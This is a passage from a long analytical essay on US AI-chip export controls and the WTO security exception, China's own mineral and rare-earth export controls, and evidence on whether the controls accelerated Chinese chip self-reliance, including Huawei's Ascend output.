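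Jaffe considers the most-favoured-nation claim weaker than it looks. No panel has applied Article I to export controls imposed for security, and the Western allies began coordinating such controls in 1949, when the GATT was almost new. Jaffe also points out that the United States, the European Union and Japan did not use Article I when they challenged China's restrictions on rare earth exports. That comparison is weak evidence, because those restrictions applied to buyers in every country, so nobody had grounds to complain of unequal treatment. Jaffe calls the case as a whole, including the security exception, a "surprisingly close call".

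The United States agreed to consultations in January 2023 but said the dispute raised political matters the WTO could not resolve. It let Taiwan, a separate WTO member, join the talks but refused Russia's request to join. China has since expanded its complaint several times, most recently in January 2025. When Jaffe's article appeared in April 2026, the case had not gone to a panel.

China could have requested a panel at any time since early 2023. It may have held back because a victory would be of little use while Washington could appeal it to a body that is not functioning. A ruling that narrowed the security exception would also apply to the export controls China has since placed on minerals. The pending case at least lets Beijing say it has taken its grievance to the proper forum.

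### A chip for a Chinese cloud company

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 1,000 Nvidia H200s to rent to customers, and BIS refuses the licence. The company is not on the Entity List. Most of its customers are shops, hospitals and app developers, but it also rents computing power to a university that does some work for the armed forces. A panel applying the 2019 test would have to go through these questions.

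| Question | Who decides | What the parties would dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Does the refusal break an ordinary trade rule? | The panel | Whether Articles I and XI cover security controls at all |
| Was the sale meant, directly or indirectly, to supply an army? | The panel | Who uses the company's chips, and what BIS knew |
| If not, did BIS act during an emergency in international relations? | The panel | How close the two countries were to conflict |
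| Is the US protecting an essential security interest in good faith? | The US, within limits | Whether it is guarding against weapons or defending a commercial lead |
| Could the refusal plausibly protect that interest? | The panel, leniently | Whether the chips would make any military difference |
| Is the refusal necessary? | The US alone | Nothing that a panel can settle |

The answer depends most on the questions about military supply and emergency, because the United States needs to win only one of them.

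On military supply, Article XXI covers trade carried on "for the purpose of" supplying an army, so it is not enough that an army could use an H200. Because indirect supply counts, the American case would be strong if BIS had a contract showing that the university would use the chips for weapons research. It would be much weaker if BIS knew only that the company rented chips to anyone who paid. The PLA's tenders show that it has sought rented computing power, but that does not establish what this company would do with these 1,000 chips.

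Evidence that a type of chip has military uses may be enough to justify requiring a licence, but refusing a particular sale calls for evidence about that sale. A presumption of denial for a whole country is therefore harder to defend under this part of Article XXI than case-by-case review, in which officials at least look at the buyer. BIS came closer to what the treaty seems to require when it moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026, though it did not give the treaty as a reason.

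Washington's argument about open-weight models fits the GATT's security exception badly, because an army that downloads a published model receives no chips or computing time. Such downloads may be the most important way American chips help the PLA, but the negotiators of 1947 had physical goods in mind, such as iron ore and scrap metal.

For that reason, the United States might prefer to argue that an emergency existed. Kim (2025), writing about American chip subsidies, reads the panel rulings as confining the exception to war or a complete break in relations. On that reading the chip controls would fail too, since the two countries trade heavily and their presidents met in May. But the 2019 definition is wider and includes latent conflict and heightened tension. American lawyers could point out that BIS issued its first chip rule in October 2022, two months after China held large military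 exercises around Taiwan. They would find it harder to defend a refusal in the summer of 2026, after both governments had spoken of strategic stability.

Whether the United States acted in good faith would depend on its stated reasons. The military aims of the October 2022 rule are security interests on any definition. They extend to military planning and autonomous systems, according to the legal summary *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*. The rule also addresses Chinese surveillance, which is a serious human rights matter but not obviously a threat to the territory or people of the United States. China would cite the language about technological leadership as well and argue that the controls are relabelled trade policy. A panel might well accept the military reasons and disregard the rest, since the 2019 report does not require a government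 to have only one motive.

The United States could also refuse to show its evidence, as paragraph (a) allows. In 1949 it would not even name the goods it considered most strategic. A panel would then have to rely mostly on public material such as procurement notices, and might conclude only that the American account was believable.

### Selling the chip for a share of the revenue

Another way to test a security claim is to check whether the government's actions are consistent with it. If the government says a chip would endanger the United States in Chinese hands, allowing its sale to China in return for a payment to the US Treasury is inconsistent with that claim, because the payment does not reduce the danger.

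The August 2025 arrangement for Nvidia's H20 chip, which gave the US government 15 per cent of the revenue, invited this objection. Liza Tobin, who had worked on China at the National Security Council, asked the *Financial Times* whether Lockheed Martin would next sell F-35 fighters to Beijing for a 15 per cent commission. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down.

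For the H200, the rate rose to 25 per cent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications, which makes charging for an export licence legally awkward. In January 2026 the administration avoided this problem by taxing imports instead. Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, and a 25 per cent tariff applies when they arrive. Trump imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, the national security law he had used for steel and aluminium. The administration also cited national security for controlling the chip and for allowing its sale.

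Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. If the levy applied to their full value, it would raise $600 million, a small sum for a government that considers these chips vital to its defence.

Critics concluded that the controls had become bargaining chips, and some of the administration's remarks support that conclusion. In July 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 sales to a deal on Chinese magnets. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said the revenue share signaled to the world that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee".

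A government's willingness to bargain over a control does not by itself show that the control was never about security. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated away whole classes of nuclear missile without anyone concluding that the missiles had been harmless. But each side gained security from those treaties because the other side gave up weapons too. Trading a chip control for magnets that American arms makers need is fairly similar, but trading it for a share of Nvidia's revenue gains the government money instead of security.

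If the fee is defended as a kind of pollution tax, which discourages a harmful activity without banning it, the rate should rise with the harm. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's processing performance, but the government's share is only about 1.7 times as high. Neither rate came with a published estimate of the risk.

The administration mainly argues that selling China older chips serves American security. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. On this view, Chinese companies that write their software for Nvidia's chips have less reason to buy from Huawei, and the United States keeps its lead and its influence. The H200 conditions partly fit this reasoning, because capping sales to China at half of what the seller ships to American customers preserves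 a gap in computing power.

The argument is coherent, but it changes the purpose of the controls. In 2022 BIS wanted to deny China chips at this level, whereas the dependence argument works only if China keeps buying them. Dependence is useful to Washington chiefly because Washington could later cut off the supply, and a Chinese official who heard Lutnick explain this would have good reason to look for another supplier. The fee doesn't fit the argument either, because it makes American chips more expensive and Huawei's more attractive by comparison.

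The Biden administration also had wider aims. Steinfeld quotes a September 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, its national security adviser, who said that export controls could be "more than just a preventative tool" and could "impose costs on adversaries". Sullivan still tied this to weakening an adversary's forces on the battlefield, which is a security purpose, whereas the revenue share has no such link. The revenue share is strong evidence against the claim that the current administration regards every H20 or H200 in China as a danger. It is much weaker evidence against the original controls, which other officials wrote and which required no payment.

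### The wider habit of calling things national security

Some American scholars who don't share Beijing's politics agree with part of its complaint. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, argued in a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *How Everything Became National Security*, that officials keep adding issues to the national security agenda and rarely remove any. His examples include climate change, ransomware, critical minerals and AI. He accepts that new technology has created real threats, but he worries that a government that treats everything as a security priority no longer has priorities. He wants policymakers to debate openly which issues belong on the agenda.

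Law professors Kristen Eichensehr and Cathy Hwang described a similar trend in business deals in a 2023 *Columbia Law Review* essay, calling it "national security creep". They studied the US committee that reviews foreign investment and found that Congress had expanded its powers and American allies were setting up similar bodies. Judges usually defer to the executive on security, but Eichensehr and Hwang suggest that they may become less willing to do so as the executive treats more ordinary transactions as security matters.

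Export controls have also spread among governments. Japan and the Netherlands restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023, and Spain added quantum computers and 3D printing to its national list. Since 2021, the European Union has also controlled surveillance technology that buyers might use to violate human rights. The military supply clause of Article XXI covers such controls only if an army is involved.

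Neither Drezner's essay nor Eichensehr and Hwang's offers a formula for deciding whether a chip is dangerous. Drezner's concern with priorities suggests it would be useful to ask BIS what it would be willing to remove from the control list when it adds something new. The bureau did relax its treatment of the H200 as better chips appeared, so the list does not only grow. Eichensehr and Hwang's work raises the question of who checks the government's judgement, and hardly anyone outside the bureau does so for chip controls.

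*The National Security Exception at the WTO*, an article by trade scholars, identifies another gap in trade law: Article XXI governs when a government may act but not which measures it may choose. Once a government has shown that an emergency exists, it can ban a whole category of goods even if inspecting the buyers would serve the same purpose. A stricter rule would forbid a broad measure when a narrower one could give the same protection. Under that rule, the ban on the RTX 4090 would be hard to defend if BIS could limit bulk orders instead, while a refusal to sell H100s to a weapons laboratory would pass easily. The cloud company would remain a difficult case, because BIS would have to show that it could not trust the company to keep military users off its machines.

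## China's own controls in the name of national security

Chinese officials were accusing Washington of overstretching national security while Xi was broadening the term's meaning at home and his ministries were building an export control system that copies much of the American one.

### From eleven fields of security to twenty

On 15 April 2014 Xi told the first meeting of China's new National Security Commission that the country needed a "holistic view" of national security (*zongti guojia anquan guan*, 总体国家安全观), also translated as the "overall national security concept". In the speech, available in English as *A Holistic View of National Security* (Xi, 2021), he named eleven fields of security: political, military, homeland, economic, cultural, social, scientific and technological, information, environmental, natural resource and nuclear. Political security, which he called the fundamental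 task, mostly means keeping the Communist Party in power. In its 2025 white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era* (Foreign Languages Press, 2025), the government speaks of ensuring that Party leadership and the socialist system "remain intact".

The list has kept growing. The website Our China Story counts 20 fields, including finance and food, and ORCA's *Unpacking China's New White Paper on National Security* also mentions data. A 2024 essay for the concept's tenth anniversary, *全面贯彻总体国家安全观*, argued that national security must also cover the risks of AI. Researchers at CSIS call the concept a "highly expansionist political-ideological construct" that now covers nearly all Chinese policymaking.

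According to the white paper, China has built security into its development "in all aspects and at all stages". The preface says that China "opposes overstretching the concept of national security", and the Chinese text's word for overstretching, *fanhua*, is the one Xi used in Shanghai. The Chinese text lists others' continued control of some key technologies among the country's security risks, but the English translation leaves this out. By that reasoning, dependence on foreign technology is a danger in itself, which is much how American officials see the loss of their lead.

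Article 3 of the *Export Control Law of China* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2020) requires export controls to "adhere to the holistic view of national security". Officials deciding whether a foreign factory may have Chinese magnets are therefore supposed to apply that view. This weakens one reply Beijing could make, that a government may worry about many things without restricting other countries' trade over all of them. Xi was complaining about measures that harm other countries, which a food security plan does not do, so the reply would be a good one if the holistic view applied only inside China.

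### Semiconductors as a security matter in 2013

Beijing was calling chips a matter of national security nine years before the American rule of October 2022. DigiChina's *Chips for China I* (2022) traces how official texts came to describe them this way. In 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, described software and chips mainly as a foundation for the economy. In September 2013 the Party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, reported remarks by Vice Premier Ma Kai and linked semiconductors to "national information security". It said this security required "secure and controllable" Chinese technology. The government's 2014 plan for the chip industry said that the industry "safeguards national security". A *People's Daily* article published with the plan warned that Chinese chipmakers were not yet strong enough to support national defence.

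Such statements make it hard for Beijing to argue that advanced chips are ordinary commercial goods. But China was subsidising its own industry, whereas the United States later stopped another country from buying them.

### The 2020 law and its reach abroad

China's Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020. It covers goods, technologies and services related to "national security and interest", and the word "interest" gives officials broad discretion. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) keeps a list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and exporters need a licence for anything on it. With the State Council's approval, the ministry can also control an unlisted item for up to two years. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) allows two extensions, so an item can remain under temporary control for up to six years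 without being listed. Exporters also need a licence for any other item if they should know that it may endanger China's security or interests.

A company denied a licence can ask the authorities to reconsider, much as in the American system, but their second decision is final.

The law also applies to re-exports, and foreigners who break it can be punished in China. Article 49 of the 2024 regulation lets MOFCOM require licences when a foreign company ships Chinese items between two other countries, or ships its own products made with Chinese materials or technology. Giovanna Maletta and Fei Su of SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, note that only the United States had claimed such authority abroad before, and that China had strongly criticised it. They also find that China's lists of foreign companies closely resemble American ones.

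| Purpose | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Listing controlled products | Commerce Control List | Dual-use export control list |
| Restricting named foreign companies | Entity List | Control list; Unreliable Entity List |
| Flagging buyers that officials could not verify | Unverified List | Watch list |
| Reaching foreign goods made with the country's technology | Foreign direct product rule | Article 49 of the 2024 regulation |
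| Reaching foreign goods that contain the country's products | *De minimis* rule | Article 49 of the 2024 regulation |

Article 48 of the law allows China to take countermeasures against any country that endangers its security or interests by "abusing export control measures". If Beijing considers a foreign export control abusive, it can treat that control as a security threat and its own retaliation as a security measure.

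### Gallium, germanium and antimony

In August 2023, China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, which are used in specialised chips, radar and infrared optics. It added antimony, which is used in ammunition and flame retardants, in September 2024. On 3 December 2024, the day after the Biden administration restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, MOFCOM imposed much stricter controls through Announcement No. 46.

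The first clause banned exports of all dual-use items to the US military or for military use. Under the second, MOFCOM would in principle refuse licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, whoever the buyer was, and would review graphite sales more strictly. Anyone in any country who passed these materials on to an American buyer would be legally liable. MOFCOM briefly cited national security and interests and non-proliferation obligations, but did not explain how civilian use of a material such as gallium in the United States threatened China.

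The security exception in world trade law covers supplies to a military, so China could defend the first clause fairly easily. The second resembles BIS's presumption of denial and applies to civilian buyers. To defend it, China would probably have to argue that there was an emergency in international relations, as the United States might for its chip controls.

The licensing system had restricted trade well before the ban. Chinese customs data reported by Reuters show that China shipped no gallium or germanium metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024, although the United States had been a leading market a year earlier. This fits SIPRI's finding that Chinese licensing has in some cases amounted to a ban. Reuters also quoted figures from the price agency Argus showing that antimony trioxide, a compound used in flame retardants, had more than tripled in price since January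 to $39,000 a tonne in Rotterdam in late November 2024, a few days before the ban.

In November 2025, after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce, MOFCOM suspended the second clause for a year. It kept the first, as the law firm GvW (2025) stressed, so American civilian buyers might get licences again but the US military could not. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026. On 24 November, MOFCOM extended it to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Analysts in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a Voice of America story reprinted by Alaska Native News, said the extension roughly matched the timing of the truce.

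In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" and said that the controls serve national security. It is hard to believe both claims about the second clause, because gallium is as useful in an American radar during a trade truce as before it. MOFCOM kept the military ban but suspended the civilian one, so its security concern probably lay with the first clause, and the second was mainly leverage.

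### The rare-earth rules of 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which make magnets stronger or help them withstand heat. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

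Car factories ran short of magnets within weeks. Bloomberg reported that Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May. In June the European car suppliers' association, CLEPA, said that production lines in Europe had shut down and that China had approved only about a quarter of the licence applications. In a 2025 survey cited by SIPRI, European importers complained that MOFCOM wanted product images and even photos of their production lines. Some of the delay came from setting up a large new licensing system.

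On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce announced much wider controls. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* covered certain magnets, parts containing them, and the "target" materials that chipmakers use to deposit thin films of metal. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export such an item to any country except China if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value. For a motor component worth $200, 20 cents' worth would be enough. Each seller would also have to tell the next buyer what share of the value was Chinese.

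MOFCOM would in principle refuse exports to foreign militaries. It would decide case by case on rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, for making memory chips with 256 or more layers, and for research on AI "with potential military uses". Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* points out that these thresholds are almost identical to those in BIS's controls on China. The notice also covered subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company. An American rule issued ten days earlier had done the same for companies on the Entity List.

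According to SMM's *The scope of rare earth items subject to this round of controls*, the ministry said it imposed the controls because foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths on for military use, harming China's security. This is a recognisable security reason, and it closely resembles Washington's fear that a civilian Chinese company will let the Chinese army use American chips.

Most of the notice never took effect. Its rules for foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but MOFCOM suspended them on 7 November along with five other October announcements, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls*. A day before the suspension was due to expire in November 2026, MOFCOM extended it to 10 January 2027 while negotiating a broader trade deal with Washington, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls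 until January 10* (2026). The suspension never covered the April 2025 licensing rules, which still apply.

### Beijing's defence and the critics' answer

MOFCOM defended the October rules in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2025). It called them lawful and moderate, and said they were "not export bans" and that every compliant application for civilian use could get approval. It also accused the United States of a "double standard" and of "overstretching the concept of national security".

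The ministry compared the about 900 items on China's dual-use list with the more than 3,000 on the American one to show that its controls are narrow. The number of items is a poor measure because one entry can cover a minor product or an indispensable one, and China dominates the supply of several materials on its list. The promise about civilian licences may be accurate about final decisions, but car factories stopped in 2025 because they needed magnets before those decisions came.

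The claim that China is defending itself has more support. The minerals ban came a day after new American chip restrictions, and the October rules came after the US had introduced several measures in three weeks. In a study for the Dutch government, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues describe how China built its control system in response to what it saw as American exploitation of supply chains. They conclude that the system's main purpose is deterrence and coercion in economic warfare, with some benefits for Chinese industry. Deterrence can be defensive, but it is a different purpose from keeping rare earths out of missiles.

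China's measures against Japan are harder to present as a reply to export controls. In January 2026, China banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi made remarks about Taiwan. It also put 20 Japanese companies on its control list and 20 on its watch list, SIPRI reports. China's commerce ministry said it wanted to curb Japan's "remilitarization". China may have a real security concern, but the immediate cause was a political statement.

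Critics mainly answer that all these measures rest on an idea of security at least as flexible as the American one. Maletta and Su find that China's mineral controls go well beyond international lists and cover materials that other governments do not generally consider dual-use. Over the same years, China sponsored three UN resolutions, in 2021, 2022 and 2024, against "undue restrictions" on access to technology for peaceful purposes.

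Xi's government does not meet the standard he set in Shanghai, and other countries have good reason to doubt that it would show more restraint if it held Washington's position in chips. But this inconsistency doesn't justify the American controls. BIS issued its first chip rule in October 2022, before any of the Chinese mineral controls described here, and whether an H200 would help the Chinese military does not depend on China's gallium controls. Anyone who condemns China's 0.1 per cent rule as overreach also has to explain why the American foreign direct product rule is different.

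### Nvidia's chips and China's own models

Beijing has also cited security to discourage purchases of chips that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government let sales of Nvidia's H20 chip resume, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over "backdoor" risks. A backdoor is a hidden way to access a chip, for example to track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, the *Financial Times* reported.

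The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, though it had some grounds for concern. American legislators had proposed that exported chips report their location, and Lutnick had just made his remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted". A government would be careless to run its ministries on chips that a rival might disable. But the regulator also sent its instructions to commercial companies. Those instructions helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers find customers. In 2019 MOFCOM called it protectionism when Washington barred foreign telecoms equipment on similar grounds.

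Limits on foreign access to Chinese AI models would conflict more with Xi's Shanghai speech, which promoted openness and sharing. Ten days before the speech, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on these models. The *Financial Times* reported that agencies had discussed foreign downloads with leading developers. In the DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati wrote that it was unclear whether officials were worried about the safety of the models or about losing know-how to foreigners.

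Whether withholding AI models would contradict Xi's charge depends largely on the motive. Withholding a model that can break into banks would fit a narrow idea of security and Xi's call in the same speech for AI that stays under human control. But if China withheld every leading model to keep its know-how at home, it would be restricting AI to protect a technological lead, which is what Beijing accuses Washington of doing.

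Chinese law would probably allow either, because MOFCOM can temporarily control an unlisted technology. China has also controlled algorithms before. In August 2020, the same month a foreign ministry spokesman said that TikTok had nothing to do with national security, Beijing added the kind of recommendation algorithms the app uses to its list of technologies that need an export licence.

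## Whether the controls drove China to technological self-reliance

Ng and Chan wrote in their AP story on the speech that American-led restrictions have kept advanced technologies from China, "spurring China's efforts to build its own know-how". This could mean that the controls gave China the goal of self-reliance, that they made China pursue it faster, or that the effort is now succeeding. If the controls gave China the goal, Chinese plans from before the controls should show little sign of it. Testing whether they sped up the effort requires comparing companies that lost American supplies with similar companies that did not. Whether the effort is succeeding depends on what China can make without foreign machines, foreign parts or smuggled chips.

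### The goal before October 2022

The Chinese government was trying to replace foreign chips long before the United States restricted AI chips. Its science plan for 2006 to 2020 promoted "indigenous innovation" and paid for work on domestic processors and chipmaking equipment. The 2014 plan for the chip industry set targets as well. Revenue was to grow by more than 20 per cent a year, factories were to mass-produce chips at 16 or 14 nanometres by 2020, and the main branches of the industry were to reach the world's leading level by 2030. (The nanometre figure names a generation of chipmaking, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area.)

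In May 2015 the Chinese government published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan for ten sectors, including chips. The plan set a target for domestic suppliers to provide 40 per cent of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. The money came partly from a state investment fund for chips, known as the Big Fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, about 204 billion in its second in 2019 and 344 billion in its third in 2024.

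The 2022 controls cannot have inspired plans made up to sixteen years earlier. American conduct may still have contributed, because Washington and its allies had limited China's access to chipmaking machines since the Cold War. Chinese officials also began linking chips to information security in 2013, the year Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance. But self-reliance was established policy by the time BIS wrote its first rule on AI chips. The policy is also unlikely to end if the controls do. Brady Wang of the research firm Counterpoint expects China to pursue self-sufficiency whether or not Nvidia can sell there, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an AP report in Macau Daily Times.

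### How losing Nvidia helps Huawei

China could use subsidies to build chip factories, but it could not easily find customers for their chips. A Chinese internet company that needed AI chips in 2021 could buy Nvidia's, which were faster and ran CUDA, the software most AI developers already used. Switching to a domestic chip meant rewriting code and putting up with more faults. The company would have had to deal with these problems alone, though the whole Chinese chip industry would have benefited.

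When the United States cut off China's access to Nvidia's best chips, Chinese chipmakers gained customers who had few alternatives. These customers' orders pay for the next design, and engineers learn from their complaints what to fix. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thinks such a cycle could improve CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, because AI developers who are short of chips have good reason to get the most out of Huawei's. It thinks the cycle is at an early stage and CANN is still years behind CUDA.

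New demand raised revenue at Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer. Fortune (2025) reported a 4,300 per cent increase, from a very small base, in the year Washington interrupted sales of Nvidia's H20.

US export controls increase demand for Huawei's processors, but they also limit how many Huawei can make by restricting chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. AP's word "spurring" describes only the increase in demand.

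China did pursue technological self-reliance more urgently after American restrictions. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut ZTE off from American parts for breaking the terms of an earlier settlement, and within weeks the company had stopped most of its operations. Trump soon arranged a reprieve, but other Chinese companies had seen how fast they could lose a supplier. In October 2020, after the United States had restricted Huawei, the Communist Party's leadership made self-reliance in science and technology a "strategic support" for national development in the 14th Five-Year Plan.

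China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, prioritizes frontier technologies, including AI. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Made in China 2025 already covered several of these fields. The goals have therefore changed less than the urgency, as one would expect if the controls sped up an existing policy. This doesn't prove that they did, because China's growing wealth and the worldwide rush into AI would also have pushed Beijing to spend more.

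Jensen Huang of Nvidia credited both governments with the development of Chinese chip companies, saying in May 2025 that "export controls gave them the spirit, and government support accelerated their development" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Huang was campaigning for permission to sell in China, so he had a commercial interest in how the controls were judged.

### Studies of the companies affected

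The best evidence that a control can stimulate research comes from a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials first proposed 77 product categories, then dropped 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, uses the dropped goods for comparison. Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods cut those imports sharply and raised their research spending by 49.1 per cent relative to the comparison group. They also filed 41.3 per cent more patents and had 30.4 per cent more active inventors.

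Patents in related technologies rose by 65.1 per cent and patents on other topics by 41.6 per cent, so the companies did more than copy the products they had lost access to. But the 2007 rule is a mild precedent for the chip controls. It covered selected goods and military uses, whereas since 2022 Washington has restricted whole classes of chips and used the foreign direct product rule to stop other countries from supplying them.

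Studies of the Entity List, which restricts US exports to named companies, disagree. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that Chinese companies produced fewer patents after Washington listed them. The whole decline came from companies that had worked with American inventors, and companies that already held many patents suffered less. If that is right, the list hurt Chinese companies by ending research partnerships as well as by stopping shipments.

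Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, compared companies on the Entity List with similar ones outside it, using data from 2015 to 2022, and found no increase in research spending. By contrast, *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, which studied manufacturers traded on Chinese stock exchanges, found that research intensity rose by 16.58 per cent in the year after a company was added to the Entity List. Part of the increase came from government subsidies, and it was larger at state-owned companies. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it can also rise when a sanctioned company's sales fall and its research budget stays the same.

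*The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* likewise found more patents and research spending among publicly traded companies between 2017 and 2022, mainly those facing strong competition and high costs. Such samples exclude Huawei because it is not publicly traded. Studies that stop in 2022 also miss nearly everything that followed the October 2022 AI chip rule.

Investors expected Chinese suppliers to gain. In an early draft of *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (2025), Liu, Ruan and Zheng studied share prices around the dates when Washington added Chinese companies to the Entity List. Shares in those companies' Chinese suppliers rose more than overall market movements would predict, while shares in their American suppliers fell. This fits the idea that the controls guaranteed Chinese suppliers buyers, but share prices reflect expected sales, not improvements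 in the chips.

The controls also seem to have reduced the flow of American technology into China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared fields that the United States had targeted with fields it had not. American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in the targeted fields, while applications from China and other countries did not fall significantly.

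Chinese inventors may not need American science as much as Washington assumes. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) matches phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with 38 million research papers and notes where the papers' authors worked. As its title indicates, the trend is toward self-reliance. However, this evidence concerns scientific ideas, which spread through publications, and published research does little to help a factory that lacks a machine.

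Together, the studies make it plausible that the controls sped up Chinese research, especially where Beijing paid for it. They do not show by how much, and none measures the effect of the AI chip controls on AI chips.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei is the best single test of whether self-reliance is working because it designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend line. In September, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarised Epoch AI's estimates for 2026. The estimates convert chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total processing performance (TPP).

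| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Trillion operations per second at 4 bits | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 8 |

Huawei nearly doubled its output in a year, but in 2026 it is still estimated to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's range, it would reach only 6 per cent.

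The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 1,000 × 8 = 8,000. That is about half the TPP of the H100, which Nvidia started shipping in 2022, and 3.4 times that of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China. By this measure, Huawei's chip is more powerful than what Washington was willing to let China buy in 2025.

Some analysts rate the Ascend 950 much higher, and Macau Daily Times reported that by some measures it is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200. The comparison is fair for memory bandwidth, which is 4 terabytes per second on the better version of the chip and 4.8 on the H200. The Ascend 950 is therefore respectable for running finished models, but the H200 is about twice as fast at the heavy arithmetic of training.

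China's chipmaking limits explain much of the gap. The densest chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine patterns on silicon, and China cannot buy the machines. SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer, costs more and ruins more chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to build competitive machines of its own before 2030.

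Memory is the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will have a slower type that China can make in quantity. The remaining 510,000, about a third, depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smugglers. Chinese companies had built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

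Even Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained foreign parts. A teardown found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Chinese engineers designed the chip, but foreign factories made its most difficult parts.

In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it relies on Chinese memory alone. On very favourable assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei might make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it would be a huge increase and enough to train many large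 models.

China's share of the world's AI computing power is harder to estimate. It is larger than Huawei's output suggests because Chinese companies also own and rent Nvidia chips, many of which are missing from official figures. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated that China had about 15 per cent of the computing power of known large AI clusters and the United States about 75 per cent. Their survey covered only a minority of the world's clusters and is now more than a year old.

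### The Atlas 950

Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which the company showed in Shanghai, compensates for weak chips by linking many of them together. Caixin's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025) reported that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has said sanctions push the company towards this approach, using lower-performance chips of its own design. The Atlas 950 connects 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard system.

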